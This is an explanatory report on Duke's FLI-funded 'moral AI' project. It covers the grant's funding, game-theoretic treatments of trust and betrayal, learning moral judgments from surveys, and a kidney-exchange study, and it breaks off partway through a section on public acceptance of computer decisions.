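# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant to Duke: "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence"

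## What did the grant pay for, and what did the project set out to do?

"How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence" was a research project at Duke University on how a computer system might make moral judgments. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies, recommended $200,000 for it in 2015. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, led the project with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg. They hoped to build what they called "moral AI", meaning AI systems that make moral judgments or help people make their own.

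### Where the money came from

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent AI researchers signed. Elon Musk then committed $10 million and gave the researchers' agreement as his reason, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI planned to spend about $6 million of this on a first round of grants.

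Applicants had until March 1 to submit a summary. By the end of that month, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had received about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by mid-May, and in July the institute named 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million.

The extra million came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker set up by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff read the first-round applications, concluded that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016) called his award "Musk-funded", a word missing from the edited magazine version, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). The description is right for the round as a whole, since Musk gave roughly five-sixths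 of the money, but FLI did not divide its list of winners by donor, so the list doesn't show whose money went to Duke. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding before it contributed, but it did not name them.

### Small budgets and yearly reports

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed projects to request about $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years. Universities could spend at most 15% of a grant on overhead, such as buildings and administration. That left Duke at least $170,000 of its $200,000 for research.

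FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought FLI had explained this poorly, and suspected that the pressure on budgets had helped push out some strong applicants. Duke received $200,000, twice that threshold and more than the average project. Excluding $1.5 million for a new research center at Oxford, the other 36 awards averaged about $150,000.

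The grant was still small, at $200,000 over three years, or about $67,000 a year. A year and a half into the round, Open Philanthropy was surprised that many three-year projects were running on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The Duke grant could pay for some student time and a good many online surveys, for which the group paid participants about a dollar each. It could hardly have supported a laboratory, which is probably why some of the group's papers list several funders.

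The full sum was also not certain at the start. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked grantees for a yearly report on progress and spending, according to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), and a committee would use the report to decide whether to renew, cut, raise or end each grant. In practice, a three-year grant went out as three consecutive one-year grants. The payments came from a donor-advised fund, an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that made grants on FLI's advice, which is why FLI's records list an amount "recommended". Duke University's *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong*, a faculty profile, lists the grant as running from 2015 to 2018, so the renewals seem to have gone through.

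### The three investigators

FLI's record lists only Conitzer, as primary investigator. He held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy, and most of his research concerned multiagent systems, in which several decision-makers with different interests affect one another. Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, was co-principal investigator. Schaich Borg worked at Duke's Social Science Research Institute. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which also funded the group, describes her as the neuroscientist of the three.

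The proposal, which the Future of Life Institute published in *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work by discipline rather than by person. Philosophy was to supply a long list of things that might make an act right or wrong, drawn from centuries of moral theory. Psychological research was to show which of them influence people when they judge a case. Methods from computer science, with some from economics, were to turn the results into something a machine could calculate with.

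### What was missing from AI, in the group's view

Conitzer's team started from the complaint that most AI systems of the day decided by consequences alone. The standard recipe is to give every possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*) for how good it is, estimate the probability of each outcome if the system takes action *a*, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

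Only the results of an action enter this sum. People look at more than results, and the proposal lists rights, roles, past actions, and motives and intentions among the things they look at. The group's term for such properties is "morally relevant features". Everyday life is full of them:

- Rights: a roommate who reads your diary has wronged you, even if you never find out and nothing comes of it.
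- Roles: at a crowded swimming pool a father should watch his own child first, though the other children matter just as much.
- Past actions: if you promised on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday, a better invitation on Friday does not release you.
- Intentions: a foot hurts equally whether someone steps on it by accident or on purpose, but we judge the two people differently.

Some moral concerns can be built into U directly. If a system should care about other people, their welfare can be added to its score. In an interview that Kumar (2016) drew on for FLI's website in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer called pure altruism "very easy to address in game theory". A broken promise is harder to treat as just another bad outcome. Conitzer found that the literature did not cover cases where one person owes another something because of what happened earlier. Two sequences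 of events can leave everyone with the same money and health, even though somebody betrayed a friend in only one of them. A score that depends only on where people end up would be the same for both. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) tried to work out what to do about this in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*.

### From features to a system

The team planned to start by identifying morally relevant features. They would review theories in moral philosophy, run surveys in moral psychology, and use machine learning to pick out factors that affect people's judgments. Machine learning might find factors that nobody had thought to ask about.

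The team next planned to make the features precise and weigh them against each other when they conflict, as when keeping a promise means invading someone's privacy. For this, the proposal draws on two branches of mathematical theory. One of them, game theory, models situations in which what happens to each person depends on what the others do. It also includes "solution concepts", rules that pick out what the players will or should choose in a given game. The usual ones assume that each player pursues only their own goals, so the team would have to extend them.

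Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. The project needed it because a machine has to act even when people disagree about morality. In the abstract for a talk at AMMCS, a 2017 applied mathematics conference, Conitzer used an example from his work with other colleagues, which was how to decide how many bags of trash sent to a landfill do as much harm as burning a gallon of gasoline. Suppose three people answer 1, 2 and 9. The average is 4, a number none of them gave, and the third person could raise it by exaggerating. The median is 2, which the third person can't raise by exaggerating, but it would also stay at 2 if that person sincerely answered 900. Social choice theorists study the strengths and weaknesses of such rules, and the same problem arises when people judge how much a promise should count against a harm.

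The final step was to build the weighed features into a working system. There are two broad ways to do this, which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call top-down and bottom-up in their book *Moral Machines*. In a top-down approach, programmers give the machine the facts and a moral theory or formal principle to apply to them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from people's answers to particular cases, without being given a theory first.

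*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes problems with both the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The top-down approach requires choosing an ethical theory, and ethicists do not agree on one. The theories are also vague, and a rule that sounds harmless can go badly wrong. A computer told to minimize harm, for example, might calculate that killing everyone now would cause the least harm in the long run. The bottom-up approach avoids the choice of theory but needs many varied examples. Without them, the machine may rely on surface details that predict people's answers only in the training cases. It may also be unable to explain its verdict.

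The Duke group tried both top-down and bottom-up approaches, though it used those labels a little loosely. *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, a page from Bass Connections, the Duke program that puts students on research teams with faculty, calls the group's kidney surveys "bottom-up" and its work with economic games "top-down". Freedman and colleagues describe the same kidney work as a hybrid, because people first said which features should count and then made the judgments from which a model estimated the weights.

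### A check on human judgment

The proposal's second aim was to let people compare their own moral judgments with the system's and so notice errors caused by bias, partiality or inattention. "In such ways, moral AI can also contribute to our own understanding of morality", the team wrote.

A machine that learned its morals from people could correct some of their mistakes. Suppose a manager excuses a late report from a friend but punishes a stranger for the same lateness. A model of how the manager judges in general, or of how most people do, would give the same answer in both cases, which would reveal the inconsistency. A mistake that nearly everyone makes is much harder to catch this way, since it will be in the training data too. Conitzer said in the interview that the same tests a hundred years ago would have produced much more racist and sexist answers, and that people a hundred years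 from now may think our treatment of animals completely immoral. He spoke of a risk of "getting stuck at whatever our current level of moral development is". Philosophical theory might offer a way out, since it can provide grounds for criticizing what most people think, but the team did not explain in the proposal how it would settle a conflict between a theory and a survey.

### How far ahead the project looked

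FLI had said it would favor research that stays useful even if AI comes to far exceed its current abilities. Work on near-term problems could also qualify if the solutions were likely first steps toward long-term ones. Duke's project addressed near-term problems. Kumar reports that the team wanted AI systems to handle the hard moral choices people face every day, and was not trying to prevent a robot apocalypse, which Conitzer considered a very remote threat. Conitzer's standard example, which he said "doesn't require superintelligent AI," was a self-driving car that must either hit the car ahead or swerve and perhaps hurt a pedestrian.

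In 2016, Conitzer thought "we're still quite far away from" AI with the flexibility of a human mind, perhaps decades, but he believed it made sense to think about it early. In the essay from May of that year, he also pointed out that predictions about AI can be far off even in the very short term. Ten years later, general-purpose AI models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

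### Which publications count

The best public evidence of what a research grant produced is the acknowledgments, where researchers say who paid. Three publications on moral AI pass that test:

- *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where Conitzer and colleagues credit the FLI project with partial support. Conitzer also thanks the Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation and the Guggenheim fellowship program.
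- The survey study by Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, who thank FLI for funding the research and mention no other funder.
- The 2020 journal version of the kidney study, where Freedman and colleagues again credit the project with partial support, next to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the National Science Foundation and Bass Connections.

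Passing the test shows that FLI helped fund the work, but not how much it contributed. The test is also fairly loose, because Conitzer thanked FLI, among other funders, for supporting some game theory research from the same years that has nothing to do with moral judgments.

Duke's Bass Connections team pages also include later papers. The page for the 2017–2018 team lists a 2022 survey of the British public on which patients should get a ventilator when there are too few, published four years after the award ended. The page for the 2020–2021 team lists the same paper and a 2021 paper on predicting trust between people. Members of the same group wrote both, but unless the acknowledgments name FLI, the papers should be counted as work that followed the grant. The award that Sinnott-Armstrong has held from OpenAI since 2022 also followed it.

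## Can game theory or machine learning give an AI a general way to make moral decisions?

Conitzer and colleagues hoped to find a general method for making moral decisions, so that programmers would not have to write separate rules for every application, such as self-driving cars or kidney exchanges. AI had progressed largely through general methods. For example, anyone who finds a better algorithm for planning under uncertainty can use it at once in many applications. Moral decision making had no such method. The group's 2017 paper, a short research proposal with no experiments, describes two possible routes to one, extending game theory and training a machine on human judgments.

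Maximizing expected value is already a general method, but it can give answers that most people reject. By this method, killing a healthy patient and using the organs to save five others is better than letting the five die, because the calculation leaves out the patient's rights and the doctor's role.

### The trust game

The paper's main example is the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe studied in 1995. Player 1 receives $100 and may give up any part of it, *x*. The experimenter triples that amount and hands it to player 2, who may return any part of what he has received, *y*. They end with:

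- Player 1: 100 − *x* + *y*
- Player 2: 3*x* − *y*

If player 1 sends $50, player 2 receives $150. If he then returns $75, she ends with $125 and he keeps $75. Together they have $200, twice what they would have had if she had sent nothing.

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Suppose both players care only about their own money. Player 2 returns nothing, however much he has received, because returning any money would leave him with less. Player 1 foresees this and sends nothing, so she ends with $100 and he ends with $0.

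In experiments, people generally do send money, and recipients generally return some. Behavioral game theorists often point out that people can't fully analyze a game in their heads. Conitzer and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason for this behavior, because the trust game is so simple. They thought many people feel it is wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them.

Altruism does not quite explain this. Suppose player 2 values each dollar that player 1 ends up with at *a* times a dollar of his own. He then returns nothing if *a* is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. A subtler kind of altruism, such as a dislike of inequality, could make him return part of the money, but he would still consider only the final amounts. He would treat $150 she entrusted to him the same as $150 from a lottery. Betrayal depends on how he got the money. He betrays her because she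 knowingly gave him a choice between benefiting them both and benefiting himself more at her expense, and he chose to benefit himself more.

### Solving the game more than once

Conitzer had worked on this problem seven years before the grant, when he and two colleagues proposed a way of solving a game that takes trust into account (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008, *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*). Conitzer and colleagues illustrated it with a "parking game" in slides from January 2017. The slides give only the moves and the payoffs, but driver 1 seems to be waiting for a parking spot and blocking driver 2. She can keep waiting or move aside. If she moves aside, he can drive past or steal the spot.

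| Moves | Driver 1 gets | Driver 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 3 | 0 |
| She moves aside, he passes | 4 | 1 |
| She moves aside, he steals the spot | 0 | 3 |

The method, as the 2017 paper summarizes it, goes as follows:

1. Solve the game as if both drivers were selfish. He would steal the spot, since 3 is more than 1. She expects this and waits, which leaves her with 3 and him with 0.
2. Change his preferences in light of that solution. He now wants her to get at least the 3 she would have had, unless this would leave him with less than his own 0. Passing gives her 4 and him 1, so he prefers to pass.
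3. Solve the game again. She can now safely move aside, and both of them do better than before.
4. Repeat, with 4 and 1 as the new minimums. Nothing changes, so the process stops.

An altruistic driver 2 would also pass, provided he valued driver 1's payoff at more than half his own. But suppose that waiting would have got driver 1 nothing. Stealing the spot would then leave her no worse off than if she had waited, so the 2008 method would let driver 2 steal it, while the altruist would still pass. Stealing gives her 0 and him 3 in both versions, and only the value of waiting has changed. To know whether he is betraying her, driver 2 has to work out what would have happened if she had waited. This is why Conitzer and colleagues thought that nobody could first write the ethics into the payoffs and then solve the game in the usual way.

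The parking game needs only one change of preferences. The trust game can need more. In the paper's diagram of it, player 1 can send only multiples of $50 and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. The same rule then gives these rounds:

| Round | Minimum player 2 wants player 1 to have | She sends | He returns | They end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $0 | $0 | $100 and $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $100 | $150 and $50 |
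| 3 | $150 | $100 | $200 | $200 and $100 |

A fourth round changes nothing. But this good outcome depends on the players moving money in large steps. If they can send and return any amount, player 2 meets the minimum in round 2 by returning what player 1 sent. Player 1 then ends with $100 whatever she does, so she has no reason to trust him. The rule forbids him to betray her, but it doesn't determine how they should share the gain.

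Conitzer's complaint that the literature did not cover debts from past actions was too strong, even for 2008. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) had already proposed a solution concept for games with successive moves and players motivated by reciprocity, and proved that a solution exists. But they were trying to explain how people behave, while the Duke group wanted a rule for how to behave ethically.

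Kumar reports that by September 2016 the group had defined an ethical solution concept, outlined a proof to justify it from basic axioms, and designed an algorithm that seemed very good at computing it. They were also building software for trust-game experiments with people in different places. The 2017 paper describes only the 2008 concept and reports no such experiments.

Before driver 1 decides, driver 2 could also earn her trust without any ethics, by giving up the chance to steal the spot. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), which FLI helped fund, studies two players who take turns giving up moves. If players can only give up whole moves, working out whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method for every case. If they can instead lower the maximum probability of each move, they can do at least as well as any achievable pair of payoffs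 in which each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018), also supported by FLI, found a similar contrast between giving up whole resources, such as weapons, and giving up fractions of them.

### What a game tree leaves out

The 2008 concept covers only games with two players and perfect information, where both can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess. It doesn't cover poker, because the cards are hidden. It also doesn't cover most of the situations the group cared about. For example, a self-driving car shares the road with many people and can't detect what they intend.

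Even with more players and hidden information, a game tree would leave out some things that matter morally. In one of the paper's examples, a runaway train is about to kill player 2. Player 1 can leave it alone or switch it to another track, where it will kill player 3. In Conitzer and colleagues' slides, the payoffs to the three players are 0, −100, 0 if player 1 does nothing and 0, 0, −100 if she switches the train. Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 therefore swaps the two branches. The labels "do nothing" and "move train" have no role in the mathematics, so any impartial rule that uses only the tree has to treat the two choices alike. Yet many people think that switching the train is wrong because player 1 would be doing harm, not just allowing it.

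The group proposed to mark one action at each decision point as "passive", such as leaving the train alone. A rule could then treat the two choices differently, but somebody would still have to decide how much the difference counts, for example whether switching would still be wrong if five people stood on the first track and one on the second. The passive action is also less obvious for a car that is steering all the time.

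Roles and relationships raise a similar problem. The slides give the example of a doctor choosing between saving her own patient and someone else's. A method like the 2008 one may capture what player 2 deserves for his actions earlier in the game, but the game tree needs an extra label if he committed a crime before the game began.

### Learning from labeled cases

The paper's other approach is to train a learning algorithm on people's moral judgments. Researchers describe many dilemmas as lists of features, ask people which actions are wrong, and give the features and answers to the algorithm. The algorithm looks for a pattern that connects them and applies it to new cases. It can classify an action as right or wrong, estimate how wrong it is, or estimate the probability that it is wrong.

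Within a single application, many of the features are easy to name. For a car about to crash, they include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a kidney, they include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. It is less clear whether a patient's large donations to medical research should count. A general method needs more abstract features that apply to both cars and kidneys. Conitzer and colleagues suggested starting from existing lists, such as the five "moral foundations" of the psychologists Haidt and Joseph: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

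A toy example in the group's slides shows how such learning works and how it can go wrong. The algorithm gets eight records, each listing whether a person has an address, a criminal record, an income and three other features, along with a yes or no decision. The slides don't say what the decision is, but it could be whether to grant a loan. The algorithm uses the records to build a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. The first question is whether the person has an address, and the next is whether they have a criminal record. Anyone with a criminal record gets a no. Someone without one gets a yes if they have no address, but if they have an address, they also need an income.

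The tree gets all eight records right, and so does the simpler rule of approving anyone who has an income and no criminal record. But the tree would approve a new person with no address, no criminal record and no income, while the simpler rule would not, and the eight records give no reason to prefer either answer. A moral AI would face the same problem whenever it met a combination of features that nobody had judged. The group listed how to generalize among its concerns, and wanted systems whose reasoning people could inspect.

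Each approach could also be used to improve the other. A program could work out whether an action betrays someone in the game-theoretic sense and pass the answer to the learning algorithm as another feature. Where the algorithm's results differ from the game theory, researchers might discover what the theory had left out. Combining the approaches seems the most promising idea in the paper, because the 2008 method gives exact answers in very few situations, while a learning algorithm can handle many situations but has only the information about betrayal contained in its features and examples.

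### How well could the group predict moral ratings?

The group tried machine learning on short stories that Clifford, Iyengar, Cabeza and Sinnott-Armstrong had published in 2015. In one, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk. People rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". According to Kumar, the best algorithm as of September 2016 predicted 55% of the ratings, while random guessing would predict 20%.

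Random guessing is a very weak baseline. If 40% of the ratings were "very wrong", a program that always answered "very wrong" would score 40% without using the stories at all. A better baseline would be the most common rating for each story, which would show whether the algorithm had learned anything about individual people. The 55% figure also treats an error of one point the same as an error of four. A score of 100% was probably impossible, since people may rate the same story differently the second time.

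The experiment did not really test the method in the 2017 paper either. The group used recommender systems, the kind of software that suggests films. Such a system might predict your rating of the stapler story from the ratings of people who agreed with you about other stories. It doesn't need a list of morally relevant features, but in its basic form it can't predict ratings for a story that nobody has rated yet. An AI in everyday use would constantly face new cases. The stories also ask about one act at a time, while in a dilemma every option may be bad. The group hoped to interpret the patterns the algorithm found and perhaps discover new moral principles among them.

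### Disagreement and shared mistakes

People disagree about morality, which raises the question of whose answers a machine should learn. For example, some think it is wrong to lie to protect a family member, and others think it is required. Conitzer and colleagues wrote that a moral AI need not give one true answer. It could follow the values of a particular person or group, which they called "a type of moral relativism". It could also hold a vote among models of many people's values, or use only the values that everyone shares. All three options have drawbacks. A vote lets the majority overrule everyone else, and shared values don't help with the lie, because people disagree about it.

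Another objection, which the computer scientists Chaudhuri and Vardi raised in 2014, is that a machine that learns morality from people can never do better than people. The paper's first reply is that combining many people's judgments may cancel out individual mistakes and so produce a better judgment than any one person's.

This works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people judge a case independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, which is much worse than one person judging alone. Averaging ratings has a similar limit. Individual errors tend to cancel out, but an error that everyone makes in the same direction, like the prejudices of a century ago, stays in the average however many people take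 part.

The paper's second reply is that machine learning might find general principles that people had not noticed and could use to improve their moral intuitions. This is more likely than the first reply to work against mistakes that people share. For instance, an algorithm might find that people condemn acts that cause suffering except when the victims are animals. People could then ask whether the exception is justified, but the algorithm could not determine whether they should give up the exception or the principle.

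In *Moral AI*, a later set of lecture slides, Conitzer went beyond simply averaging people's answers. He included a separate step to correct the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency before combining them, though someone still has to decide what counts as a bias.

### Wording, and dilemmas in plain language

People's answers also change with how a question is worded. They may respond differently to a treatment that saves 200 of 600 people than to one that lets 400 die, although the outcomes are the same. The order of the questions can matter too. Conitzer and colleagues noted that an AI meant to predict human judgments would have to copy these effects, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. They did not choose between these goals, though the project's aims called for both.

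Lists of features solve part of this problem. Both descriptions of the treatment become the same numbers, so the machine has to give them the same answer. But the people who labeled the training cases read them in a particular wording, which may have affected their labels.

A more basic reason the group used features and game trees in 2017 was that AI could not yet work from a dilemma described in ordinary language. Language models can now read such a dilemma, give a verdict and explain it. They can also play the games. *LLMsPark* (2025), a benchmark of strategic play, has language models play the prisoner's dilemma and a repeated version of the trust game, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or cheat. A high score shows skill at the game, but a skillful player may still be a poor judge of when cheating is wrong.

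Researchers therefore no longer have to turn every dilemma into a tree or a list before a machine can process it. But that step removed differences in wording, and with a simple enough model it let people see which features had led to a verdict. A language model receives the wording along with the facts, and the explanation it produces may not describe the real cause of its answer.

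## What did the project learn from people's judgments about kidneys and computers?

The Duke group tried out its ideas on kidney exchanges, where computers already help decide who gets a transplant. Studying only one kind of decision let the group ask people directly which features of a patient should count. In separate surveys, it asked whether people want computers to make decisions like this at all.

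The kidney study was also the subject of an undergraduate honors thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017). The group ran the surveys between fall 2016 and summer 2017, presented a paper on the results at a conference in 2018, and published a longer version in 2020. In the 2018 paper, Freedman and colleagues thanked only two funders, FLI and the National Science Foundation.

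### How a kidney exchange works

A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a relative or friend can donate the other to a patient whose kidneys have failed. Often, though, the donor and patient are incompatible. Suppose a woman with blood type A has a willing donor with type B, and a man with type B has a willing donor with type A. The two pairs can swap, with each donor giving a kidney to the other's patient. A kidney exchange finds such swaps, including some among three or more pairs. In the United States, living donors provided 6,419 kidneys for transplant in 2024, and 23.4% of these transplants came through exchanges (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

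Kidney swaps can include only a few donor-patient pairs because surgeons perform all the operations at the same time. Otherwise, a donor might back out once their own patient has a kidney, since nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ. A three-way swap requires six operations and at least nine doctors.

This limit makes the best set of swaps hard to find. A fast method can find the set with the most transplants if an exchange allows only two-way swaps, but the computer scientists Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007) that the problem is NP-complete with three-way swaps. A pool of 5,000 patients can contain about 400 million possible two-way and three-way swaps, and most of them conflict with others because each donor gives only one kidney. Their algorithm could still find the best set for more than 10,000 patients, and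 a leading American exchange adopted it.

Sometimes several sets of swaps are equally good. Suppose a second man with type B joins the exchange, and he too has a donor with type A. The woman's donor can help only one of the men, so there will be two transplants whichever man gets the kidney. An algorithm that only counts transplants will choose between the men arbitrarily, depending on details of the software. Most real exchanges also give some patients extra weight, but Freedman and colleagues say these weights are often opaque and set ad hoc by a committee. They wanted to base such choices on the moral judgments of ordinary people.

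### Which features should count?

The group first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to imagine a country writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person named four patient features that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the American system already considered, such as medical compatibility.

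People mentioned age most often, with 80 saying it should count and 10 saying it should not. Behavior that affects health, such as diet and drug use, was second (53 to 5), and health problems unrelated to the kidneys, such as cancer, were third (44 to 9). Far fewer people mentioned whether a patient had dependents, such as small children (18 to 5), so the group kept only the top three factors.

These numbers partly reflect what came to people's minds. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. Only nine people said that a criminal record should count, but Freedman and colleagues noted that perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked directly. More people might also have said that dependents should count if the survey had asked about them directly.

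### From choices to scores

The group gave each of the three features two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then each judged all 28 possible pairs of patients, deciding which of the two should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 choices. They took seven minutes on average, or at most about 15 seconds per choice.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other major health problem | How often people chose this patient | Score |
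|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

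Youth mattered a great deal. A 30-year-old who either drank heavily or had had cancer still ranked above a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, but a 30-year-old with both drawbacks ranked below that 70-year-old. At either age, heavy drinking lowered a patient's ranking more than cancer did.

The survey had no question about people's reasons. Some people may have passed over the heavy drinkers because they blamed them for their illness, and others because they expected the drinkers to damage the new kidney. A doctor could correct a mistaken belief about how long a kidney will last, but has no special authority on whether patients are to blame for their illness.

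The scores in the last column come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every choice as a contest between two patients. Each patient *i* has a score *p_i*, and the probability that a randomly selected participant prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is:

P(*i* over *j*) = *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*)

A computer finds the scores that make the actual choices most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the group set the highest score to 1. For the top two patients in the table, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 0.81, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the patient who has not had cancer.

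The highest score is about 361 times the lowest, which means that almost everyone would choose the top patient over the bottom one. It doesn't mean that people thought saving the top patient was worth as much as saving 361 patients like the bottom one. The ratio would be just as extreme if everyone thought the top patient only very slightly more deserving.

### Transplants first, scores second

The group then added the scores to Abraham and colleagues' algorithm, in two steps:

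1. Ignore the scores and find the largest possible number of transplants. Call it *Q*.
2. Among all the sets of swaps that include at least *Q* patients, choose the one whose patients have the highest total score.

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. If it can help either three low-scoring patients or two patients, one of whom has the top score, it helps the three. Freedman and colleagues limited the scores this way because the survey had only asked people to choose between individuals, so they had no evidence on whether people would rather save two patients with high scores or three with lower ones.

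To test the scores' effect, the group simulated an exchange in which patients and donors arrived and left every day. Half of the matches failed, since late medical tests or a surgeon's refusal stop many real ones. The group ran 20 five-year simulations with the standard algorithm, which breaks ties arbitrarily, and 20 with the new one.

Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of the pairs. The standard algorithm gave all eight kinds of patient about the same chance of being matched, while the new one matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. The favored patients therefore gained at the expense of the others.

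Almost all of this difference came from pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. A patient with type O can only receive a kidney from a donor with type O, and a donor with type AB can only give to a patient with type AB. When there are too few suitable kidneys, the scores affect who goes without. Many patients are hard to match. Lentine and colleagues report that 53% of the adults on the US kidney waiting list in 2024 had type O.

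### Only the order mattered

The group also replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 for the top-ranked kind of patient down to 0.993 for the bottom. This can change which patients the algorithm chooses. Suppose it can save either one top-ranked and one bottom-ranked patient or two second-ranked patients. The first pair has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second pair does under the evenly spaced numbers (1.998 to 1.993). In the simulations, though, the change made very little difference to who got matched.

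Counting how often people chose each patient puts the eight in the same order as the Bradley-Terry model does, so the model isn't needed to rank them. It would be more useful with a realistic number of features. Ten features with two values each would make 1,024 kinds of patient and more than 500,000 pairs. That is too many for anyone to judge, but a model could estimate the scores from a sample of the pairs.

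Using only the order can also turn a narrow majority into a fixed rule. According to the scores, about 60% of people would give a kidney to a 30-year-old heavy drinker rather than a 70-year-old who rarely drinks. When a tie comes down to these two patients, the algorithm picks the younger one every time. A lottery with 60-40 odds would reflect the disagreement better, but the group didn't test one.

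### Should a hospital use it?

Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their scores for real patients. The participants were online workers who may not represent the public, and they had no expert advice about, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Two values per feature are also too few, since a real exchange has patients of every age. The researchers wanted patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part in any real version, but said the right mix wasn't obvious. Medical training, for instance, doesn't seem to help much in judging whether it should matter that a patient has small children.

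Freedman and colleagues did conclude that there were "no fundamental technical obstacles" to building such a system. This seems right, but whether exchanges should prioritize patients in this way is a harder question, and they took no position on it. The standard algorithm gave every kind of patient about a 62% chance of a match, which some people would consider fairer than favoring the young. The survey could not settle the question, because participants had to pick one patient in every pair and could not say that both deserved an equal chance.

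A feature can affect an algorithm's decisions even when it is left out. Most participants thought that race should not count, so the researchers left it out of the profiles, and the algorithm could not learn to use it directly. But if heavy drinking or cancer is more common in one racial group than another, a rule about health will still affect the groups differently. The researchers acknowledged that subtle biases of this sort could remain.

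### Do people want computers to decide?

Kramer and colleagues gave people 18 scenarios and asked whether humans or computers should make the decision in each. In one, a newly founded country had to choose how to set prison sentences. Others were about everyday matters, such as how closely a car should follow the one in front. The group surveyed three samples of 98, 98 and 100 people on Mechanical Turk.

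People who thought computers were good at complicated tasks were more likely to want them to make the decisions. Familiarity also seemed to matter. People who had heard of or experienced computers making a particular decision were more favorable to computers in 16 of the 18 scenarios in the second sample, but in only 7 in the third. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI and also found, as they had expected, that people with more experience of AI were more accepting of it.

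Age made no difference in the Duke surveys, and personality and moral values made no consistent difference. For example, people who cared more about moral purity were more favorable to computers in the second sample but not in the third.

More surprisingly, letting a human override the computer made no significant difference. But the samples were too small to reliably detect a modest effect, and patients may feel differently from online workers. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, cites research on UK transplant recipients, who were generally open to AI but wary of using it unsupervised for high-stakes tasks. They wanted clinicians to remain responsible.

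### Changing people's minds

The link with familiarity may exist because computers first took over the jobs that people were happy to give them. To test whether familiarity itself makes people accept computers, Kramer and colleagues ran an experiment on kidney exchanges, which few participants knew about and on which average opinion was close to neutral.

Participants gave their preferences on six scenarios, read a short article about kidney exchanges, and then answered again. One group read only a basic article on how exchanges work, which included the point that either humans or computers could run them. A second group also read that computers already ran some exchanges, a third read instead that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates than humans, and a fourth read both additions.

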